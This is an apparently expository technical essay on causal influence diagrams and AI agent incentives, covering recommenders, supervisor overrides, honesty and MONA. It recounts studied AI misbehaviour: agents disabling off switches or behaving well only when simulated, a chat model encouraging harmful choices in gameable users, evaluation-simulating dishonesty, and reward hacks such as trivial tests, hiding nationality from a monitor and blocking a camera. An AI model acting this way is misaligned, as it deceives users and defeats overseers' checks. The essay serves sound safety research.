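Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small artificial world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every action as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long way.

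They then made the agent choose at random 10% of the time. If it pushed the person in by accident, it took the short path afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, since the agent responds to changes without having a reason to cause them. Designers might be less happy with the equivalent in a recommender with a fixed baseline, which would show polarising posts to someone who had become extreme for other reasons.

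The second test used an existing simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more loyal to the site and visited more often. Users also grew more interested in the topics they saw. The simulation trained many recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and used the path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy.

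All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommenders stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it showed users the same topics more often.

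The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand influence from many directions, but acknowledge that stability is easier to disprove than to prove.

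The score is also hard to measure over more than one step. Suppose today's post makes a user more loyal. Her loyalty affects tomorrow's clicks directly, which the method allows, and may also affect them by exposing her to more posts that change her preferences, which the method excludes. The calculation uses her actual loyalty for the first route and the loyalty she would have had under the default for the second. No experiment can give one user both on the same day. A simulation can rerun the same user with the same random noise to get both, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

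Designers also have to draw the causal graph, at least partly observe psychological states, and decide which parts of a person's life count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call the last a complicated ethical decision.

### When the graphical tests can be trusted

Kenton and colleagues draw a general rule from the recommender example, which is that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. They don't prove the rule separately, but point out that Theorem 3, on converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back, needs a similar condition. They leave open whether the incentive tests could be extended to cases that break the rule.

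They consider the condition reasonable for many systems because causal modellers often assume something stronger, the *principle of independent causal mechanisms*. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Agents break the first of these assumptions. Kenton and colleagues' rule requires independence everywhere except for decision rules.

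The log-trained predictor breaks both parts of the principle. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.1 changes the predictor, and anyone who knows how moderate and extreme users click can work out s from the predictor alone: (0.80 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.8. A reward that counts clicks has neither problem, because the code that counts them stays the same however users form their opinions. Replacing that reward with a learned estimate removed an arrow from the diagram but created a dependence that the diagram could not show.

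To apply the rule, a modeller can check, for each chance and utility node, whether someone fitted its function to data. If so, she has to find out what else shaped that data.

The rule may be stricter than necessary. In a later forum post, Everitt and colleagues say the condition is that no other mechanism adapts to "the relevant intervention". Suppose the company trains its model of users' original opinions on a survey of people who have never visited the site. That model depends on the opinions people start with, which breaks the strict rule. But it doesn't depend on how posts change opinions, so there is no reason to doubt a verdict about that effect.

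Redrawing the predictor as a second agent would formally satisfy the rule but would not make the verdict valid. If the diagram includes the predictor's accuracy on the logs, the prediction becomes a decision, because training adapts it to be accurate. The dependent mechanism is then a decision rule, so the rule permits its dependence. But the system now has two agents, like the actor and the critic, so the single-agent tests no longer apply.

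### Evidence from systems trained on feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

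Users' approval was thus part of both the training signal and the evidence that the model was ready, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong things. The episode shows a deployed system adapting to how people respond, but OpenAI reported no measurements of users' opinions or preferences that could show whether the people changed too.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But long-term ratings come from users whom the assistant has had more time to influence, so those ratings could reflect its influence in the same way as the recommender's logs.

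In controlled experiments reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. Some users, whom the researchers called gameable, gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The two groups differed in their background descriptions and in how they rated replies, so the model had adapted to what each group rewarded.

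In another setting, closer to the recommender, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Its advice raised its ratings by changing what users did, much as a polarising post gets clicks by changing what users think. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but argue that a model could learn to identify the few users who would respond this way.

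Correcting the training signal only partly helped. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chat model stopped telling users that failed ticket bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk them out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. They also doubt that existing proposals, including path-specific objectives, are enough without unrealistic assumptions.

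*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which optimises language models for simulated audiences, warns that the models' output could increasingly shape what people prefer, and calls for tests with real people, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. Until someone runs such tests, the simulations are better evidence about what training can produce than about how much real users would change.

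Users may also defend themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that a recommender affects their opinions. It compares users who always consume the same amount with users who cut back, either steadily or in response to what is happening. Cutting back can prevent or limit unwanted shifts while still letting people benefit from the site. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies similar users in a social network and calculates their expected opinions in the short and long term. Both papers rest on assumptions about how opinions change. Reactive users also complicate the causal diagram. If people consume less when a site tries to change them, the way their opinions respond depends on the site's policy, so a modeller would have to draw their consumption as a decision and treat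 the whole system as a game.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence directly. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and sets separate limits on the accumulated difference and on the shift in any single step. Unlike a path-specific objective, these limits also restrict side effects.

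However, a limit on influence does not remove the incentive to influence people as much as the limit allows. Suppose the original recommender, which is rewarded for actual clicks, may raise a user's chance of becoming extreme by at most 0.1 compared with always showing calm posts. Showing her the polarising post raises that chance by 0.8, so the recommender can show it with probability 0.125. Doing so raises expected clicks from 0.50 to about 0.54, so a system that maximises clicks will go right up to the limit. Enforcing the limit also requires measuring preferences. Where nobody can observe them directly, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation under each policy. The company can observe those choices under the policy it runs, but it has to estimate them for the baseline.

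## Deciding when the system can adapt

The recommender that learned from old logs changed its posts only after the company had collected new logs and retrained it. Kenton and colleagues define agents by whether they would adapt, so a modeller who says a system is or isn't an agent has to say over what period it could adapt, and whether that period includes its design or training.

### The thermostat and its designer

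A thermostat set to 20° switches the heater on whenever the room is colder than that. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. At 18° the thermostat switches the heater on, and it stays on as the room cools to 17°. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gets the same result by connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner. The thermostat never adapts, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have made the thermostat switch on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

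The thermostat reacts to the temperature, but this reaction is not adaptation. The reading and the switch are object-level variables, and the rule that connects them is a mechanism. An experimenter can learn the rule by warming or cooling the room, which changes the reading. To find out whether the rule would change, the experimenter has to change what the switch does.

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes once training stops. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important fact, that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

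By this test alone, agents are very common. Engineers would have built a longer bridge if the river had been wider, so a bridge together with its engineers also passes. The label "agent" becomes informative once the modeller says which part adapts and how quickly. A river might widen for decades before anyone rebuilds the bridge, whereas a recommender that retrains every night can adapt to changes in its users' behaviour by the next morning.

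### Two mistakes about a frozen policy

Suppose a company trains the original recommender on actual clicks, freezes its policy and releases it. Some months later, extreme users lose interest in the site, as in the earlier variant. Polarising posts now get 0.32 clicks instead of 0.80, less than the 0.50 for calm posts. The frozen policy still shows polarising posts, and they still make 80% of their readers extreme.

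Training selected the released policy because of how polarising posts change people's opinions, and the posts keep changing opinions whether or not the system adapts. An analyst who tests only the released policy will find that it doesn't adapt. She may then mark the choice of post as a chance node, find no incentives in the diagram and wrongly call the system harmless.

Another analyst may make the opposite mistake. He correctly marks the post as a decision because the training process adapts, but then uses the diagram to predict what the released system will do. Calm posts are now optimal, so he expects the system to switch to them and sees no need to step in. He might also suggest changing the reward function to penalise polarising posts. But neither the users' loss of interest nor the penalty will affect the system's posts until the company retrains it.

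Drawing a separate diagram for each period avoids both mistakes. In the training diagram, the post is a decision and clicks are the utility, which explains why the policy favours polarising posts. In the diagram for the released system, the post is a chance node with a fixed function, and an ordinary causal calculation gives the 0.32 clicks and the 80% of readers who become extreme. A change to the users is pre-policy if it happens before training and post-policy if it happens after release.

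If the company retrains on the first day of every month, a change made on the third has no effect on the policy for about four weeks. The system adapts over a quarter but not over a week, so an experimenter who stops before the next retraining will miss the adaptation.

### Learning when a supervisor can step in

Even during training, a learning algorithm may adapt to some changes and ignore others. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies systems that may carry out a different action from the one they chose, for example because a supervisor steps in.

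Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 1 or a long route worth 0.5. Whenever it chooses the short route, a supervisor stops it with probability 0.6, and a stopped trip is worth 0. The short route is worth 1 if the robot actually takes it, but choosing it is worth only

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

An algorithm that values executed actions assigns 1 to the short route and 0.5 to the long route, so it selects the short one. When the supervisor stops the robot, this algorithm attributes the zero reward to stopping rather than to the short route. An algorithm that values intended actions selects the long route, because it assigns 0.5 to that route and 0.4 to the short one.

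Langlois and Everitt analyse such cases by adding one function to the standard model of states, actions and rewards. The function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. It can also represent damaged motors or errors from compressing a policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

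Four algorithms differ in how they use this function. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they take every override into account. Q-learning scores an executed action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. Sarsa comes in two versions, which differ in the next action they use. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action its policy picks, and reaches the same solution as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the system carries out, so it allows for future overrides but not for an override of its current choice.

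The two versions of Sarsa differ if the robot enters the short route and the supervisor may stop it one step later. The table gives the value each algorithm assigns to the short route, ignoring discounting. The long route is always worth 0.5.

| Algorithm | Supervisor acts at once | Supervisor acts one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 (short) | 1 (short) |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 (short) | 1 (short) |
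| Empirical Sarsa | 1 (short) | 0.4 (long) |
| Evolution strategies | 0.4 (long) | 0.4 (long) |

Suppose a button at the start disables the supervisor for a penalty of 0.1. In the second version, pressing it and taking the short route is worth 0.9. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learn to press the button, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do not press it, because they already value the short route at 1.

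Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a system can evade overrides. It can steer the world towards states where overrides constrain it less, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also shape its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in, for example by appearing easy to interpret. Their diagrams allow an incentive for both under evolution strategies, for only the first under empirical Sarsa, and for neither under Q-learning or virtual Sarsa.

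### What the algorithms did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which an agent does a task either in simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in each case. When the agent acts in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real one abort, which earns −3. The agent chooses where to work, but ends up in the other place 10% of the time.

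All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The expected rewards below follow from the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

| Algorithm | Place it chooses | Choice in simulation | Choice in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (the supervisor aborts it) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (the supervisor aborts it) | 0.6 |
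| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality would earn a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more by behaving well only when the supervisor simulates it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

In the off-switch experiment, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Ignoring overrides led to worse behavior in another environment, where an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves would replace most of its own. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two avoided it. No algorithm did what designers would want in both environments. A designer can get both results by having the learner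 record the action it intended, so that the random moves count as part of the environment. But this works only if the change to the action depends on the chosen action and not on the policy as a whole.

The researchers who designed these two environments had suggested that an algorithm's behaviour in them depends on whether it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or of a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its own policy but behaves like Q-learning. A modeller therefore has to look at the update rule itself.

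The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and they require the system to take every action in every state repeatedly. A supervisor who blocks every dangerous action breaks this condition, because the system never learns how bad those actions are. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. It behaved differently from all the other algorithms they tested, and they left describing its behaviour precisely to future work.

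### Redrawing the override diagram

A reader of Langlois and Everitt's diagram could conclude that the agent sees each override before it acts. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that the diagram treats the policy as the decision because the agent doesn't fully control its actions, and that the information link from P_A represents what the agent might learn about overrides in training. Under the first reading, a robot would know before each trip whether the supervisor would stop it, so it could take the short route when it wouldn't be stopped and the long route otherwise. It would earn 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Under the second reading, the robot would know only the probabilities and could earn at most 0.5.

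The corrected diagram by Kenton and colleagues has a node D for each action the robot intends and a node X for each action it executes. D affects the next state through X. In the mechanised graph, an arrow from the mechanism of X to the decision rule for D shows that the robot would learn a different rule if the supervisor stepped in more or less often.

The correction assumes that the agent learns an optimal policy, which in general has to take overrides into account. A Q-learner ignores them, so an experimenter who tested one would not find the arrow from the mechanism of X. The test can even miss the Q-learner's decision. To check that the robot chooses a route for its effects, she has to break the link between the intended and the executed route, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide which route it takes. The Q-learner still observes the reward from each route. If she lowers the value of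 the short route from 1 to 0.3, its intended choice switches to the long route, even though its intentions no longer affect anything. A terminal edge has to disappear under these conditions, but this one remains, so the algorithms label the intended route as a chance node. The Q-learner has switched between policies that perform equally well, which Kenton and colleagues' assumption about ties rules out.

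### Adapting with frozen weights

A policy can also adapt after training if it has a memory. The bandit algorithm from an earlier example always follows the same rule, but the arm it favours depends on which one gives rewards. A neural network could learn the rule in training and keep following it with frozen weights, as long as it had a record of its last choice and reward.

A language model's context, the text it can draw on when producing its next output, can serve as such a record. Suppose a model controls the reversed heater and keeps a log. After logging several times that switching the heater on made the room colder, the model may start switching it on only when the room is too warm. If a new session starts with an empty log, the old behaviour returns.

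Whether the policy has changed depends on what counts as a round, as it did for the mouse whose cheese moved every morning. If a whole session is one round, the log is an observation, and the policy is a fixed function from logs to actions. If each use of the switch is a round, the rule connecting temperature to switch may differ between the first step and the two-hundredth. The second description is more useful for judging whether the model will respond to a change during a session.

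An experimenter can test this by keeping the weights fixed and reversing the heater in three groups of sessions. The model gets no information in the first group, a log in the second and an explicit warning in the third. Failing to adapt in the first group is little evidence against agency, since the model had no way to learn of the change. If the model adapts only in the third, it can use a warning but can't infer the change from the log.

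### What a system that adapts must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what a system has to know to adapt without retraining when someone tells it what has changed. They measure performance by *regret*, the expected utility that a policy loses compared with the best possible one. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The task has one decision and one utility, and the utility function is known. The model includes every common cause of its variables.
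- The decision does not influence any of the environment variables that determine the utility. A diagnosis meets this condition, because it doesn't change whether the patient is ill.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so at least some changes call for a different decision.
- The agent has low regret under every *local intervention* and every mixture of them. A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it or reversing it. Hiding one of the agent's observations also counts. A mixture applies several interventions with chosen probabilities.

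If regret is always zero, the agent's policies determine the full causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. If regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may leave out weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all models. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as when a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

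The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system earns 1 for correctly diagnosing a simulated patient as ill or healthy, and sees nothing about the patient. Normally 20% of patients are ill. An experimenter tells the system that she will make each patient ill with probability α and otherwise leave them alone. The share of ill patients is then α + (1 − α) × 0.2. An optimal system answers "healthy" until this share reaches one half, at α = 0.375. Someone who didn't know the normal rate could work it out from the switching point:

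(0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2

She then repeats the experiment after exposing every patient to an infection, and the system switches at about α = 0.17, which implies an illness rate of 0.4. When she prevents all exposure, it switches at about 0.44, which implies a rate of 0.1. The system only answers "ill" or "healthy", but she can infer from where it switches that exposure causes illness and how strongly. Since the normal rate is 0.2, she can also work out that a third of patients are normally exposed.

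Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a correct causal model can work out the best policy for any such change. Such a model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for adapting well. Training may not provide one, because records of symptoms and diseases alone generally don't show which causes which. A learner that can't tell isn't guaranteed to respond well when either changes.

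A trained model that met the theorem's conditions would be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, at least for the changes it can handle. It would change its decisions when it learned that their consequences had changed, without a designer or further training. The thermostat is not an agent by this definition because it has no way to receive information about such changes. But the theorem doesn't show that any existing model meets the conditions. Levine points out that it also doesn't show how, or even whether, the system represents the causal model internally.

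The second condition excludes the cases that matter most in the incentive analysis. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a recommender whose posts influence opinions, which in turn influence clicks. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks, because they used the condition mainly to simplify the proofs.

### Later theorems

*General agents contain world models* covers tasks in which actions change the environment. Instead of responding to changes in the world, the agent has to pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. An investigator offers it a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which one it is better placed to achieve. From enough such choices she can estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. If the agent's failure rate is δ, the error in her estimate is at most

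√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the mouse on the ice, P is 0.75. With a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most 0.22 if the mouse can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.07 if it can handle 101. This method doesn't work on an agent that is good only at goals it achieves with its next action, because such an agent can behave optimally without revealing any of these probabilities.

The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state and that the environment never changes, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still fail the thermostat test. It might use an accurate model of the heater to bring a room to any requested temperature, then keep relying on that model after someone reversed the heater. A modeller therefore has to test separately whether the agent can pursue new goals on request and whether it notices that the world has changed.

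*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also builds on both earlier papers and proves theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

An investigator who wants to test a real model with these results must also be able to do so in a practical number of experiments. The 2024 proof assumes that she can query the agent's exact policy as often as she likes, but in practice she sees one action at a time. Levine's September 2026 list of open problems includes how many experiments she would need to recover the causal model to a given accuracy. He suggested starting with two-variable diagrams.

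## Applying the diagrams to language models

Developers train language models partly by rewarding outputs that people or other models approve of. Researchers have drawn this process as a causal influence diagram, with the output as the decision and the reward as the utility. One such analysis proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee an honest model, but another proves that a particular method removes an incentive to cheat. The implications of either result for a finished model depend on whether the model pursues the utility in the diagram.

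### Questions the developers cannot check

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about models that have information the people questioning them lack. In its main example, a model answers questions about the weather. Sunshine (Y) influences three measurements, such as temperature and rainfall. The model receives the measurements and a question, then outputs an answer (D). The utility (U) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

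A variable is *observable* at a decision if an information link runs from it to that decision, and *latent* otherwise. The developers see the same measurements as the model, but nobody has recorded the sunshine, so they can't base a reward on it and the diagram has no arrow from Y to U. They can reward correct answers about temperature, but they also want reliable answers about sunshine.

The model may be better able to answer because it has more data or because it interprets the same data better. For example, a drone's operator may receive the same laser scans as the drone's software but be unable to interpret them.

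An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the model considers most likely, so that for every other value y′

Pr_A(Y = y | pa) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | pa).

Here pa is what the language model observes, and Pr_A is the probability according to its own causal model of the world. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can make a call that is honest but not truthful.

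The paper defines an agent as anything that returns a policy when told how its environment has changed. This definition is much weaker than Kenton and colleagues' because it includes systems that always return the same policy. A *robustly capable* agent must return an optimal policy for every change.

A training strategy has three parts: an objective that uses only variables the developers observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns the data into a trained agent. The task is to find a strategy whose trained agent is capable and answers honestly, even about latent variables.

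### Why correct feedback is not enough

Rewarding true answers looks promising. The paper proves that if an agent's observations always determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that a system that adapts well enough must have learned an accurate causal model.

In practice, the reward depends on somebody's judgement of what is true. A second diagram therefore adds a node E for the evaluator. For example, a model labels code as correct or faulty, an engineer makes her own judgement, and the model earns a reward when the two agree. During training, the engineer can tell whether the code is correct. Later, the model also receives code with faults too subtle for her to notice.

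The model could aim to give the right label or to give the engineer's label, and both goals fit the training data equally well. The paper calls an agent with the second goal an *evaluation simulator*.

Suppose every fault in the training data is obvious, so the engineer is always right and the honest agent and the evaluation simulator both score 1. After release, half of the code contains a subtle fault that the model can detect but the engineer cannot. The honest agent still labels everything correctly. The evaluation simulator calls the faulty half correct, so it is right 50% of the time. If the engineer were still scoring the answers, the simulator would get 1 and the honest agent 0.5.

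The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but does make them under some other distribution of cases. It also assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between all agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has four steps:

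1. Define one utility function that rewards matching the truth and another that rewards matching the evaluator.
2. In training, the evaluator is always right, so both functions have the same optimal policies.
3. An agent that always maximises agreement with the evaluator is therefore optimal in training by either standard, and the strategy may produce it.
4. Where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer.

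This is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. A more general lemma extends the argument to any training objective for which another objective has the same optimal policies in training but very different ones elsewhere.

The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training. Suppose the engineer always passes faulty code in a language she barely knows. A model that can predict this gets more reward by agreeing with her than by labelling the code correctly. The paper proves that every robustly capable agent then becomes an evaluation simulator.

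### What the theorem assumes

The impossibility theorem shows that training *may* produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely this is. The result relies heavily on the indifference assumption, which is that training could produce any capable agent. Under that assumption, training could produce a dishonest agent if any capable agent is dishonest, and the paper's contribution is to show that there is always one.

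Real training algorithms favour some solutions over others, and the diagram doesn't show whether they favour honest ones. The theorem also covers only strategies that judge agents by their behaviour. Feedback based on a model's internal workings could distinguish two agents that give identical answers, and the paper recommends research on this.

Other assumptions concern who decides, what they observe and what the agent maximises.

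| Assumption | How it could fail | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes the only decision, and the evaluator is a chance node | The evaluator adapts, perhaps by checking suspicious answers more closely | The system becomes a game, so the optimal answer depends on the evaluator's policy |
| Answers don't affect the evaluator or the facts in question | The model persuades the evaluator or changes the facts | The proofs about capable agents being truthful and about predictable mistakes no longer apply, but the impossibility theorem still does |
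| The model and the developers use the same variables | The model divides the world up differently | Some questions may have no honest answer under the definition |
| The evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside training | The evaluator is right everywhere | An evaluation simulator would also give true answers |
| The agent maximises one utility function under every change | The model follows habits, or has different goals in different settings | The theorem no longer applies, and neither utility function predicts the model's answers |

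The definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to do very badly by the original objective, but the proof shows only that the two goals lead to different answers to at least one question. If the engineer missed one fault in every thousand pieces of code, a model that simulates the engineer would be dishonest, but it would still be right 99.9% of the time, which hardly counts as doing very badly.

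The other gap is in the detailed version of the theorem about predictable mistakes. It requires only that the agent be capable under a training distribution, but the proof depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees accurate beliefs only for agents that adapt to a wide range of changes. A less adaptable model might have learned the engineer's mistakes as facts, in which case its honest answers would be wrong.

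### Rewarding one step at a time

The other analysis covers *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent hacks that need several steps, such as writing an easy test and then poor code that passes it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise the current reward plus the expected later ones:

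r_i + E[r_{i+1} + … + r_T].

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), maximises only

r_i^I + r_i^A.

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

Farquhar and colleagues draw ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA as causal influence diagrams. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from each action through all later states to all later rewards, and every reward counts as a utility. For MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count as utilities for the current action. The test for instrumental control incentives therefore rules out any incentive to control later states or rewards. It still allows an incentive to control the state that the action immediately produces and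 the approval itself, so the system may have an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's merits.

The paper states in its theorem that both kinds of agent "have" the remaining incentives, but the graph shows only that the agents could have them. It also informally describes a control incentive as a gain from controlling a variable directly, which is closer to the definition of value of control. Neither slip affects the main result, because a MONA diagram has no path from the later states to a utility, so control incentives and value of control are both absent for those states.

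### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and a larger reward if its code passed them. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was hacking the reward. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Because long code was penalized, this received slightly more reward than sorting the list. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list, and it received less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The two methods differed in this way across ten runs of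 each.

In the second experiment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, seeing only its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the most a model could earn without using nationality was

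0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher while keeping the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

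The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to earn only one reward. An agent that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. A MONA agent with good approval pushed in one box, as intended.

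These environments are simple, and the researchers designed them so that multi-step hacks would be rewarded. In the coding task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at the task to improve. The results show that the method can work, but not how often such hacks would arise in ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may prevent those systems from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

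### When approval brings the incentive back

MONA's benefits depend on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tested an approval signal based on outcomes in the loan task. The model wrote a summary, a frozen model used it to make the loan decision, and the result became the approval. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the tone influenced the frozen model. A diagram with a single approval node would omit the frozen model's decision, and so would not show the path from summary to decision to approval.

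An approval signal can also reintroduce the hack without creating such a path. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected later reward under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward. They present this as evidence that the method can perform well. In the grid, however, the best policy for the original reward is to block the camera, which earns 2 instead of 1, apart from a small penalty for each step. An overseer who calculated approval this way would approve of blocking the camera, and the MONA agent would do it.

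The MONA diagram would look the same, and the conclusion drawn from it would still be correct, because the agent's reward would be fixed before the later states occurred. But the approval function would depend on how later states produce reward, much as the recommender's click predictor depended on how posts changed earlier users. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by calculating approval from a policy that pushes in only one box. They describe the 2021 recommender as a special case of MONA, so the designs' shared weakness isn't surprising.

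The researchers rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest option is for the overseer to predict how they would complete the task themselves after the agent's action. This is very restrictive, so for most purposes the researchers prefer that the overseer predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The overseer could consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice that a loan summary contains a hidden clue about nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention the clue. At the other extreme, basing approval on the real outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

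MONA also can't prevent hacks that take only one step. The coding model could pass its tests by writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Looking fewer steps ahead isn't guaranteed to be safer, either. An agent may take the first step of a hack because it looks good for other reasons, and then be able to complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because an agent is unlikely to find a long one by chance.

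### Does the model pursue the reward?

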